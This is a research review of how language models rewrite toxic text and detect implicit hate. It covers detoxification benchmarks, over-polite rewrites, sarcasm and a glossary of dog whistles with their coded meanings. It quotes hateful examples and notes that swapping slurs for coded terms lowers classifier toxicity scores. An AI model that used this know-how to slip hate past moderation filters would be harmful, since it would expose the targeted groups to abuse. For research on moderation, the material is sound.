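Park's experiment tests the instruction to change only the hateful parts. Qwen2.5, a small open model, rewrote 60 English texts with each of two prompts. One listed the harmful words and told the model to rewrite only those. The other told it to make the sentence respectful while preserving its meaning as far as possible. Thirty-one people compared each pair of outputs without knowing which prompt had produced which, then chose the main reason for their preference.

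The freer rewrite won on 39 texts and the local edit on 15, with no clear winner on the other six. Raters who preferred the freer rewrite most often said that the local edit left too much harm (36% of these choices) or that the freer rewrite removed more (29%). Those who preferred the local edit mostly said that it avoided unnecessary changes (42%) or kept the meaning better (27%).

The difference was much greater in what Park calls the mild group, where the freer rewrite won 26 times and the local edit once. In the strong group, the local edit won 14 to 13. Half of the texts came from an existing hate-speech dataset, where Park counted posts labelled offensive as mild and posts labelled hateful as strong. Park sorted the rest personally. "Mild" therefore doesn't mean implicit, but the result fits the idea that offence which doesn't depend on one harsh word needs more rewriting.

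The examples show how each kind of edit fails. When someone swore at another person and called them a waste of space, the local edit removed only the swear word and kept "You're a waste of space." Raters preferred the freer version, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", by 25 votes to 4, though it is still a criticism and in some offices would be a cutting one. For "You're a liar and a fraud", the freer version became a proposal that the two people "clarify the situation". Raters preferred the local edit by 23 to 8 because it kept the accusation of dishonesty in softer words. In a third case, the local edit changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment". The rest of the sentence still told the person to think before speaking, so most of the words matched the original even though the criticism had become praise.

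Which prompt looked better depended on the weight given to each automatic measure. On the 30 texts from the hate-speech dataset, the local edit won 87% of comparisons when only BERTScore counted and 23% when only the fall in toxicity counted. Any joint score requires choosing how to weight the measures, and the right balance may differ between an insult that depends on one word and one conveyed by the whole sentence.

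### SAFE-TD's simulated judges

Another language model might detect covert harm that classifiers miss. Phan, Boyce and colleagues (2025), in *Same Same but Different*, propose SAFE-TD, in which three simulated roles assess each rewrite from different points of view. They argue that human evaluation is expensive and inconsistent, and that existing automatic measures often miss what is socially sensitive. Several points of view could help with implicit hate in particular, because members of the targeted group may notice an insinuation that others miss.

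This is a short paper with a preliminary analysis. Its abstract reports four types of outcome without naming them and identifies a critical risk that a model may produce implicit hate speech that looks neutral but keeps the harmful meaning. That agrees with the preprint's conclusion. The abstract gives no rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Whether simulated judges can replace people is uncertain. Park had GPT-4o judge the same 60 pairs as the human raters. On the 43 pairs where both had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the people 67% of the time. But both mostly chose the freer rewrite, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, the agreement was close to zero (a kappa of 0.07). GPT-4o also preferred the freer version about equally in both groups of texts, so its choices didn't show the difference found in the human ratings. A judge with three assigned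 roles might do better, and Protasov and colleagues found that language models' toxicity ratings were closer to people's than a classifier's were. But the roles all depend on a language model, so all three could miss an insinuation that the model doesn't recognise.

### Which human judgements would settle it

A low score after rewriting could mean that the offence has gone or that the classifier can no longer detect it. To find out which, researchers could show people only the rewrite and ask what it implies about whom. A second group could then compare the answers with the implications written out in Latent Hatred. If readers still infer the same implication, the rewriter has not removed the toxicity, whatever the score. A control group should read the original posts, because some people will miss the implication even there. The readers should include members of the targeted group, and researchers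 should ask separately whether any legitimate point in the original survived.

The existing human ratings answer only parts of this. Agarwal and colleagues asked raters how much hate remained, but most of the posts were explicit, and the raters weren't asked what the rewrites implied. A rewrite with a hidden insult could even score higher on relevance, since keeping the hateful claim keeps it close to the original. Park's raters could say that one version left too much harm, but only compared with the other version, and they weren't asked what the harm was.

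The closest test comes from *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study meant instead to spare content moderators some of the distress of reading hate speech. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the offensive expressions in Korean news comments with euphemisms. In a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", for example, GPT-4o changed the word to "embarrassing moment". Eighty people, divided into four groups, each judged 50 hateful and 50 ordinary comments and decided which to delete.

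| What the group saw | Average severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Share of hateful comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 62% |
| Softened expressions | 3.66 | 67% |
| Hidden name of the target | 3.56 | 54% |
| Both changes, with the originals available on a click | 3.58 | 71% |

Readers found the softened comments slightly less hateful but deleted them about as often as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. The euphemisms changed the tone, but the prejudice was still plain enough to act on. Hiding the target lowered the severity by a similar amount, and one reader said a comment felt vague or meaningless until they clicked to see whom it was about. A vague reference would probably hide less in a real discussion, where the topic often makes the target obvious.

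The researchers had told GPT-4o to keep the meaning, and they discarded rewrites that strayed too far from the original. Underlining in the comments also drew attention to the changed words. The experiment therefore can't show how often GPT-4o leaves the prejudice in when someone asks for a harmless rewrite. But its method is workable. One group reads the originals, another reads the rewrites, and each group decides what to delete. Neither the preprint's abstract nor SAFE-TD's reports such a comparison for implicit hate.

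## ToxiRewriteCN: sarcasm, emoji, sound-alike words and dialogue in Chinese

In the HateBuffer study, GPT-4o's euphemisms softened the tone of hateful comments but left the prejudice in place. ToxiRewriteCN, a Chinese dataset, is designed for the opposite task of removing the abuse while keeping the tone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, created it because language models often turn angry messages into courteous ones. In their example, a customer complains about a slow delivery, using words such as "trash" and "idiot". A keyword filter would block the message, and an over-polite rewrite would lead the service agent to mistake the complaint for a suggestion. A good rewrite drops the insults but still sounds annoyed.

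Each of the 1,556 items contains a toxic text, a list of its toxic words, and a rewrite that keeps the writer's anger, sarcasm or dissatisfaction.

### Five settings and no hate speech

The texts come from six older Chinese collections and fall into five settings. The paper gives each setting's share of the dataset, so readers can calculate how many items each contains.

| Setting | What the model has to handle | Share | Items |
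|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Openly rude wording | 52.63% | 819 |
| Single-turn dialogue | A short exchange | 39.52% | 615 |
| Emoji | An emoji that stands for part of the insult | 3.15% | 49 |
| Sound-alike words | Harmless characters pronounced like the insulting ones | 2.51% | 39 |
| Multi-turn dialogue | Up to 13 turns by up to three people | 2.19% | 34 |

An English writer could use the same disguises by typing "duck off" or replacing the word "pig" with an emoji. The emoji and sound-alike items come from ToxiCloakCN, a collection of toxic sentences that researchers disguised in these ways to test hate detectors. Once a reader decodes the disguise, the insult is usually plain, so these items are more like the masked swear words in the DetoxLLM tests than like insinuation.

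Wang and colleagues removed every text that the older collections had labelled as hate speech or as an attack on a group, because they consider such texts unsuitable for rewriting. This rule would exclude the veiled stereotypes in Latent Hatred. They also attribute models' low scores in Chinese to hate speech and identity attacks in the TextDetox data. That may be partly right, but the 2024 competition's toxicity classifier also gave low scores to the human rewrites in Chinese.

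The team then rechecked each remaining text with Qwen-Max, a commercial Chinese model, and kept only those the model confidently identified as toxic. Like the classifier filter in ParaDetox, this step would drop any veiled insult that the model missed. A further check that the toxicity was mild enough to rewrite left 5,132 candidates.

### What happened to the 5,132 candidates

Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each candidate, with instructions to replace vulgar or toxic expressions with civil ones, keep the emotional tone and leave everything else unchanged. Three native speakers then reviewed the drafts.

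| Decision | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the draft unchanged | 482 | 9% |
| Corrected the draft | 1,085 | 21% |
| Discarded the text as non-toxic | 709 | 14% |
| Discarded the text as too toxic | 2,856 | 56% |

The annotators then checked about a third of each other's work, and 11 more items were removed because their rewrites scored below 4 out of 5 for detoxification or tone.

More than half of the candidates were too toxic to rewrite, even though they had passed an earlier check meant to exclude such texts. Annotators judged another 14% not toxic at all. Deciding which texts a rewriter should handle is evidently hard, even when people and models work together on a dataset without hate speech.

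Of Qwen-Max's drafts for the 1,567 texts that the annotators thought worth rewriting, they accepted only 31% without changes. The paper doesn't say what was wrong with the others, and some corrections may have been small. Still, this is the study's largest human check of a prompted model's work. The result is much worse than in the later test, where a classifier rated 84% of Qwen-Max's rewrites as non-toxic.

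### Clean words in toxic sentences

The test covered 17 models, counting Qwen3-235B twice, apparently because it ran with and without its reasoning mode. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and no worked examples. They didn't test a rewriter trained on profanity, such as the mT0 baseline from TextDetox, so we can't tell from the results whether prompting works better than that kind of training on these texts.

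One of the two main measures of toxicity counts how many of the labelled toxic words have disappeared from the rewrites. The other uses a classifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, to judge the toxicity of each rewrite as a whole. Another classifier, built on the same model, sorts the rewrites by tone into toxic, neutral and polite. The desired result is "neutral", a slightly misleading name because a good rewrite may still sound angry.

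| Model | Toxic words removed | Classed non-toxic | Tone: neutral | Tone: polite | Tone: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 88.2% | 67.2% | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.6% | 84.1% | 64.5% | 10.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 74.1% | 43.4% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 56.8% | 4.8% | 38.5% |

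Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the largest share of toxic words but did much worse than GPT-4o at detoxifying whole sentences. Although 97.9% of Gemini's rewrites contained none of the labelled words, only 80.9% passed the toxicity classifier, so at least 17% contained no labelled words but were still classified as toxic. For GPT-4o, the figure is at least 9%. A platform that checked only for the labelled words would have approved all of these rewrites.

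Some of those rewrites probably replace the original insult with a new one, which the word count doesn't include. In others, the rest of the sentence may be hostile. But the classifier could also be mistaking anger for abuse, a particular risk when the task is to keep the anger. Wang and colleagues think reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro preserve emotion so faithfully that the classifier flags the result. They didn't have people read these outputs, so it isn't clear how many of the flagged rewrites a reader would find offensive.

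Unlike the classifiers in earlier tests, both of these were trained on ToxiRewriteCN itself, so they should recognise its insults instead of scoring them as harmless from the start. But they may give higher scores to outputs that resemble the dataset's own rewrites. The tone classifier also needed polite examples, which the dataset doesn't contain, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from.

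### From single sentences to dialogue

The overall scores depend mostly on the results for single sentences, where most models did well. The next table shows the share of rewrites classified as non-toxic in each setting.

| Model | Single sentences (819) | Single-turn dialogue (615) | Emoji (49) | Sound-alike words (39) | Multi-turn dialogue (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 80.5% | 75.5% | 82.1% | 52.9% |
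| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 65.2% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 93.0% | 76.6% | 59.2% | 69.2% | 55.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 90.5% | 55.1% | 36.7% | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 75.8% | 40.8% | 59.0% | 61.8% |
| Margin of error for GPT-4o | ±1 | ±3 | ±12 | ±12 | ±17 |

The last row gives the usual 95% margin in percentage points. For a score of about 55% on 34 dialogues, the calculation is

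1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 34) ≈ 0.17

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The order of the models in the multi-turn column therefore means little. DeepSeek-R1 looks like an exception to the general collapse, but its lead over GPT-4o is 26 dialogues to 18, and some of that could be luck.

GPT-4o's fall from 96.6% to 52.9% is much too large to be due to chance. Its fall to 80.5% in single-turn dialogue is smaller but is measured on 615 items, so it is the most dependable evidence that conversation is harder to detoxify than isolated sentences. DeepSeek-V3 and o1 scored similarly on single sentences, at 95.6% and 90.5%, but differed widely on the emoji texts, at 75.5% and 36.7%.

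Wang and colleagues attribute the multi-turn results to hostility building up over several turns, which requires a model to follow the whole conversation. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that a model has more chances to fail in a long dialogue. The word-removal percentages for this setting are all multiples of 1.25, which implies that the 34 dialogues contain 80 labelled toxic words, or about 2.4 each. GPT-4o removed 87.5% of them. If it had the same chance of missing each word, it would clear every toxic word from about 73% of the dialogues, and it actually did so in 25 of the 34, or 74%.

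So in at least seven dialogues, GPT-4o removed all the labelled words but the result still counted as toxic. The same happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro in at least 14. The researchers' explanation may well apply in these cases, because a reply such as "Of course you would think that" contains no toxic word but can sound contemptuous after a quarrel.

However, the classifiers are least reliable on dialogue. One labelled 18 of o1's 34 multi-turn rewrites non-toxic, while the tone classifier labelled 28 of the 34 toxic, so the two disagreed on at least 12. With this much disagreement, it is impossible to tell how much of the apparent failure comes from the rewriters and how much from the grading.

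The other automatic scores are even less useful. GPT-4o's similarity to the original rose from 90.7 on single sentences to 98.9 in multi-turn dialogue, on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of a long dialogue needs no change, so the rewrite matches it almost everywhere. That is a likelier reason for the rise than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the added context helps models preserve content. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, scored 99.6 on the same dialogues, but only 32.4% of its rewrites passed as non-toxic, so it seems to have copied most of the abuse.

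### Over-polite rewrites

The tone classifier labelled 14.6% of GPT-4o's rewrites over-polite, 21.5% of Llama 3 8B's and 21.3% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models with the fewest over-polite rewrites tended to leave more toxicity in. For o1, 4.8% of rewrites were over-polite but 38.5% were toxic, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 5.0% and 36.4%. A low rate of over-politeness is a good sign only if the toxic share is also low. Llama 3 8B did badly on both measures, so its problem wasn't just too much caution.

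Llama 3 8B was also over-polite far more often in single-turn dialogues (35.5%) than in single sentences (11.6%). Wang and colleagues write that politeness didn't rise in the harder settings, which is true of most of the larger models but not of this one. The small chat models in the DetoxLLM tests similarly tended to answer conversational text instead of rewriting it. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may respond as one when the input looks like a conversation.

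Annotators compared a neutral and a polite rewrite of each of 100 texts, produced by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and chose the neutral one 79 times. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the preference is clear for single sentences and single-turn dialogues, which made up 92 of the texts. Only three texts used emoji, three used sound-alike words and two were longer dialogues.

The wording of the question also matters. Annotators had to pick the version that better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity, and that wording encourages them to take the writer's side. Park asked English speakers which of two rewrites was more appropriate overall, and they mostly chose the freer one because the other left too much harm. The two results don't contradict each other. Both groups might have chosen an angry complaint without insults, which is harmless and faithful, if they had been offered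 one.

A third experiment shows how far readers may let the writer's meaning go. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, worked on arguments from online debates that were unsuitable because of excessive emotion, lack of seriousness, unclear language or similar faults. They started with a prompted LLaMA model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those with a high reward. The reward was

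α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

where α sets the balance between staying close to the original and satisfying a classifier of appropriate language. A separate penalty stopped the model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Fifteen native English speakers then compared the rewrites of 225 arguments, including some that people had written.

| Version | Classed appropriate | Automatic similarity (0–1) | Similarity rated by people (1–5) | Ranked first |
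|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 62% | 0.62 | 4.17 | 3% |
| Trained, equal weights | 83% | 0.47 | 3.38 | 3% |
| Trained for appropriateness alone | 96% | 0.25 | 2.65 | 45% |
| Human rewrites | 77% | 0.39 | 3.48 | 20% |

(The similarity measure is a rescaled BERTScore, so its values run much lower than scores without rescaling.)

Readers preferred the version that kept the least of the original, ranking it first more than twice as often as the human rewrites. But some said it occasionally reversed or neutralised the writer's position by changing a single word such as "not" or by adding counterarguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that they measured only the reader's point of view. When a platform offers a rewrite before posting, the author also has to accept it, and few would accept a version that argues for the other side.

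One of the three roles in AMEND, the system Wang tested on ParaDetox, prompts a small model to keep the writer's stance and turn hostility into firm, assertive language. Used alone, this role had a joint score of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for a role that paraphrased the whole sentence and 0.46 for one that changed as little as possible. The score measures the absence of listed words, overlap with the human rewrite and tidy punctuation, not whether the rewrites stayed firm. But the result suggests that asking a model to stay firm needn't make its rewrites worse.

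Training can also help with tone. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 ToxiRewriteCN pairs, along with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on the other 556. The share of rewrites classed as non-toxic rose from 73.0% to 83.8%. The share classed as neutral in tone rose from 45.0% to 66.7%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same texts. The tone classifier was trained on the same dataset, so it probably favoured a model trained to imitate those rewrites. Even so, a gain of 22 points from 1,000 examples suggests that over-politeness comes partly from a model's training data, and that trained rewriters can do more than delete swear words.

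### Sarcasm as a tone and sarcasm as an insult

ToxiRewriteCN treats sarcasm as part of the tone that a rewrite should keep. But in the colleague's remark about calling the newspapers, the sarcasm is the insult, and a rewrite that kept it would have failed. The dataset can't be used to test how models handle remarks like that one, because every item comes with labelled toxic words, the most common of which is "disgusting", with 230 appearances. The dataset also doesn't label which texts are sarcastic, so there is no separate score for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sarcasm may need finer annotation than theirs.

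*Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022) already listed sarcasm as one difficulty in detoxification, because understanding it requires knowledge of the outside world. To recognise the newspaper remark as an insult, for instance, a reader has to know that finishing work on time isn't news.

Peer reviewers seldom swear at authors, but they can be scathing. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (Luo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) collected 313 English sentences from reviews of scientific papers, 131 of which annotators judged toxic. It defines four kinds of toxicity: emotive or sarcastic comments, criticism without constructive advice, personal attacks and excessive negativity. One example of an emotive or sarcastic comment is "Did the authors even read the submission guidelines?" Perspective API gave the 313 sentences low toxicity scores, with an average of 0.03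 and a maximum of 0.32.

GPT-4 also did badly when asked only whether each sentence was toxic. Its agreement with the annotators was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06). Kappa rose to 0.56 when the prompt included detailed definitions of the four kinds. This suggests that a model prompted to rewrite subtle insults may need a description of what counts as an insult in that setting.

The team then had GPT-3.5 revise 35 of the toxic sentences, and human evaluators preferred 28 of the revisions to the originals (80%, with a margin of error of about 13 points). Only ten of the sentences came from the emotive category, which includes sarcasm and several other faults, and the paper doesn't give separate results for that category. The experiment therefore shows that an early prompted model could soften harsh reviews, but it provides very little evidence about sarcasm.

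The instructions, which called for a "more friendly, professional and encouraging" sentence that kept the original criticism, also pushed the model towards over-politeness. Some revisions kept the objection, as when "I find this assumption absurd" became "I respectfully disagree with this assumption". But when a reviewer called a paper's novelty "incremental", meaning slight, the model changed the sentence to present this as "a positive aspect of the study". The evaluators rejected that revision because it reversed the criticism. They accepted another in which "needs serious rewriting" became "would benefit from a thorough revision", although an author might reasonably read the new wording as making the changes optional.

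Sarcasm also tends to be filtered out when such datasets are built. Luo and colleagues kept only sentences that all the annotators agreed on. One excluded sentence mocked the authors for writing that a figure "says it all". One annotator considered the sentence sarcastic, while the other saw nothing toxic in it.

Evidence from hate detection suggests how much a model trained mostly on open abuse can miss. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets, of which 31% were hateful. Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, and the team recorded how each of these conveyed its hostility. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 on most of the data and tested it on the rest, using F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are hateful with the share of hateful tweets that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 100.

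| Type of hate | F1 of the fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 84 |
| Implicit, through sarcasm or figurative language | 4 |
| Implicit, through a cultural or historical reference | 2 |
| Implicit, by other indirect means | 5 |

The proportions in the paper imply the test contained only about 16 sarcastic or figurative tweets, so the difference between scores of 2, 4 and 5 is meaningless. But a score of 4 still means the model found almost none of them, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 failed in the same way. One tweet that Llama 3 labelled harmless asked Iran's clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", a mock offer that alludes to hanging them.

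Implicit hate accounted for 22% of the hateful tweets that a prompted GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for the fine-tuned Llama 3. Bokaei and colleagues take this as a partial improvement, but GPT-5 had lower recall overall (68% against 79%), so it probably missed more hateful tweets in total and may have missed just as many implicitly hateful ones. GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hateful, an error that would lead a rewriter to make unnecessary edits.

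All of this concerns detection. A rewriter is given text already known to be toxic, but it still has to find the offensive part. Bokaei and colleagues tested this step separately by having the fine-tuned Llama 3 mark the hateful words in tweets that people had labelled as hateful. Its F1 was 58 for explicit hate and 14 for implicit hate. When it failed on implicit hate, it usually marked nothing. A rewriter with the same weakness would return the tweet unchanged or alter the wrong part.

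No English benchmark appears to test whether a model can detoxify a sarcastic insult. The closest material is the irony category of Latent Hatred, but its posts mock groups of people and have no rewrites. To test sarcasm between colleagues, researchers would have to collect the remarks and the conversations around them, as well as rewrites.

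## Dog whistle datasets: what a rewriter must know to edit the right sentence

A reader who knows the situation can usually recognise sarcasm, but recognising a dog whistle also requires knowing its coded meaning. A rewriter must then judge whether the writer intended that meaning, because the same word can be harmless in one sentence and hateful in another.

### "Cosmopolitan" in three sentences

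Most people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or a cocktail, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, illustrate the coded use with "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", which echoes a US senator's 2019 speech. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, add a harmless sentence about the cocktail and imagine people later shortening the code to "cosmos". The table gives invented examples of how two crude rewriters could handle these sentences.

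| Original | Word list that deletes "cosmopolitan" | Prompt that asks only for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| "I love drinking my cosmopolitan" | "I love drinking my" (spurious edit) | Unchanged (correct) |
| "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" | "We need to end the experiment" (missed toxicity) | "Perhaps we should reconsider the cosmopolitan experiment" (missed toxicity) |
| "Those cosmos are ruining America" | Unchanged (missed toxicity) | "Those cosmos are not helping America" (missed toxicity) |

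The word list ruins the sentence about the cocktail. It removes the code from the second sentence, but in-group readers may still know which experiment the writer means. The prompt leaves the cocktail sentence unchanged and makes the other two more polite, but keeps the coded word.

A carelessly written prompt can also cause spurious edits. The prompt printed in *Text Detoxification* doesn't mention coded meanings, but it lists "politically sensitive material" among the things to remove, so a model that followed it literally could delete a sincere argument about national identity. One of the prompt's worked examples starts with a complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to unrepentant rapists than to married gay people. The sample answer, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops the complaint and insults churchgoers instead.

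The right edit depends on what the writer meant, which the words alone may not show. Sasse and colleagues use "They are creating a cosmopolitan society" as their coded example, but the same sentence would be praise in a travel magazine. A writer who objects to well-travelled elites might accept "We should value national traditions more" as a rewrite. If the writer used "cosmopolitan" to mean Jewish people, the sentence is probably non-detoxifiable, because it contains only hostility to them.

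### A glossary of 340 terms

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from the United States, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They drew on academic work, news reports, blogs and community wikis. Each entry explains the coded meaning and gives a real example with its speaker and context.

The glossary also sorts the terms by function. The table puts the glossary's categories into three groups, and the last column applies them to rewriting, which the paper doesn't do.

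| What the term does | Terms | Example | Difficulty for a rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals who the speaker is | 87 | Symbols and in-group names | Deleting the signal often leaves the message intact, but a classifier may see nothing to delete |
| Stands for an idea, policy or joke | 118 | "Law and order" | The writer may really be discussing the policy |
| Stands for a group of people | 135 | "Cosmopolitan" | Replacing the name may leave a hostile claim about the group |

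Some dog whistles aren't hateful. An evangelical Christian might say "wonder-working power", for instance, to let other evangelicals know that they share a faith. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in the glossary also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. Antisemites have used "the Federal Reserve" as code, but most people who mention it are talking about the central bank. A rewriter that treated the glossary as a list of words to delete would damage a lot of ordinary writing.

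### What GPT-3 knew about the terms

The team tested whether GPT-3 could explain the terms. The version they used is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They wrote 12 prompts for each of 480 terms and variants, which produced 5,760 answers. Only some prompts defined "dog whistle", and half asked what the term "secretly" means rather than just what it means. The first author checked every answer by hand.

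| Prompt | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% correct | 29.6% correct |
| With a definition | 43.7% correct | 54.3% correct |

GPT-3 gave the coded meaning of 80.3% of the terms at least once, so it had often learned a meaning that it didn't mention when asked plainly. A detoxification prompt that only asks for a polite version has the same weakness as the plainest prompt here, since it doesn't suggest looking for a second meaning.

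GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely by target group. Across all prompts, it explained homophobic terms correctly 74% of the time, although the glossary has only six of these. The rate was 65% for Islamophobic terms, 53% for racist ones, 46% for antisemitic ones and 23% for transphobic ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many transphobic terms were too recent to appear often in the training data, and that people often put them in profiles and screen names instead of posts. A rewriter with such gaps would protect some groups much better than others, and an average score would not show the difference.

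GPT-3's accuracy also depended on the kind of code. It did best on names that stand for a whole group, such as the use of financier George Soros's name to mean Jewish people, and explained 62% of these correctly. It correctly explained only 26% of arbitrary substitutes, such as "Google" and "Skype", which white supremacists adopted in place of slurs because nothing about the words suggests the meaning.

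When asked for examples of dog whistles, GPT-3 listed only 45% of those in the glossary. It listed 69% of the terms that politicians might use and 13% of those from internet slang.

The prompts in all of these tests either named the term or requested a list. Finding a dog whistle inside a message is closer to what a rewriter does, but GPT-4 was tested on only five examples of this. It found and explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner cities", but got either the term or the meaning wrong in two transphobic examples. The fifth example was "Did you see Kyle?", which imitates the sound of the Nazi salute "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 suspected white supremacy but invented a link to a hand sign. A rewriter given that explanation might try to remove a reference to a gesture that isn't in the message.

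### Lower toxicity scores for coded names

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested how dog whistles affect the toxicity scores given by Perspective API. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, such as one calling a group disgusting, and filled the gaps with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle, producing 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective scored the dog whistle versions as less toxic than either of the others, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

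The rest of each sentence was still openly hostile. A rewriter trained or selected for low Perspective scores could therefore learn to change "Jewish people" to "cosmopolitans" and leave the hatred in place.

However, some of the lower scores may be reasonable. The racist terms included "thug" and "gangbanger", and a reader who sees only "thugs are disgusting" may think the writer means criminals. Even slurs, especially antisemitic ones, scored lower on average than ordinary group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise that they referred to a group.

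### Silent Signals: sorting coded from ordinary uses

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish coded uses of dog whistles from ordinary ones. They searched US congressional speeches and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums for the glossary's terms. The search found about 7 million passages, with coded and ordinary uses mixed together.

The first experiment tested whether models could find dog whistles without being told which word to examine. Of its 100 sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a glossary term innocently, and 25 contained no glossary term. For comparison, 62 crowd workers answered the same questions, choosing the term and its meaning from a list of options.

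| Accuracy | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which words are it? | 49.0% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

Models beat the crowd workers on every question, but they were much better at detecting that a sentence contained a dog whistle than at identifying which words it was. Sometimes they picked another provocative phrase in the sentence instead. A rewriter that made this mistake would soften that phrase and leave the dog whistle in place, and anyone who didn't know the dog whistle would think the edit had succeeded.

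Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They told the model the term and its coded meaning, showed it about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which ones used it as a dog whistle. The test set had 124 sentences covering 13 terms, and two members of the team had labelled each sentence. To reduce errors, the researchers repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. With this method, up to 96.2% of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as coded really were, but the model also missed more of the coded sentences.

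The Silent Signals dataset came from applying the method, with three repetitions, to a random sample of more than 100,000 passages from the search. It contains the 16,550 passages that GPT-4 consistently marked as coded. They cover 298 dog whistles and date from between 1900 and 2023, with 13,220 from Reddit and 3,330 from Congress.

When the researchers checked 400 of the passages by hand, 85.3% used the term with its glossary meaning. Including terms with a different coded meaning raises this to 89.4%. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as code for Muslims, but some Reddit users apply it to liberals. A rewriter with only the glossary's definition would misjudge whom such a comment attacks.

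Precision on the small test set had been 95.7% with three repetitions. Some fall is likely whenever coded uses are rarer than in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of coded uses and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. In a test with 50 of each, it flags 45 coded and 5 ordinary sentences, so its precision is 90%. Now suppose that only one use in 20 is coded. Out of 1,000 sentences, the model flags 45 of the 50 coded ones but also 95 of the 950 ordinary ones:

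45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The same model would then make more than two unnecessary edits for every necessary one. These rates are invented, but they show why a platform can't use a balanced test to predict how many harmless sentences a rewriter will change.

Most of the remaining errors in Silent Signals were passages where the speaker mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, a member of Congress warned that the Muslim world feared the US "terrorist campaign" would become a war on Islam. The speaker was criticising the association between Muslims and terrorism, and a rewriter that removed that association would weaken the criticism. A rewriter therefore needs to know whether the speaker endorses the coded meaning, as well as the term and what it means.

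The researchers checked only passages that GPT-4 had marked as coded, so their 85.3% doesn't measure how many dog whistles the model missed in the rest of the sample. A rewriter would leave those missed dog whistles in place.

### FETCH! and the search for new terms

GPT-4 did well on the sorting task partly because the researchers supplied the coded meaning, which nobody can do for a term that isn't in a glossary yet. Sasse and colleagues designed the FETCH! benchmark to test whether a program can find such terms. The program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in them, and has to find the rest. Those terms aren't necessarily new to the language models tested, which may have seen the glossary during training.

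Older methods look for words used in similar contexts to known dog whistles, and nearly all of them failed. The researchers' own system, EarShot, converts each post to an embedding and finds the closest match to each post that contains a known dog whistle. One version prompts a small language model to list the dog whistles in the matching posts. The other keeps only the posts that a hate-speech classifier or language model flags, then extracts their most important words.

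The benchmark's main score, F₀.₅, combines precision (P), the share of suggested terms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of hidden terms that the program finds:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

It gives precision more weight because a person would have to check the suggestions. The table uses a scale of 0 to 100.

| Posts | Best older method, F₀.₅ | EarShot version | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
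|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 from Reddit, each with a dog whistle | 5.9 | Asks a model | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| 300,000 from Gab, a far-right network | 1.9 | Filters, then extracts words | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
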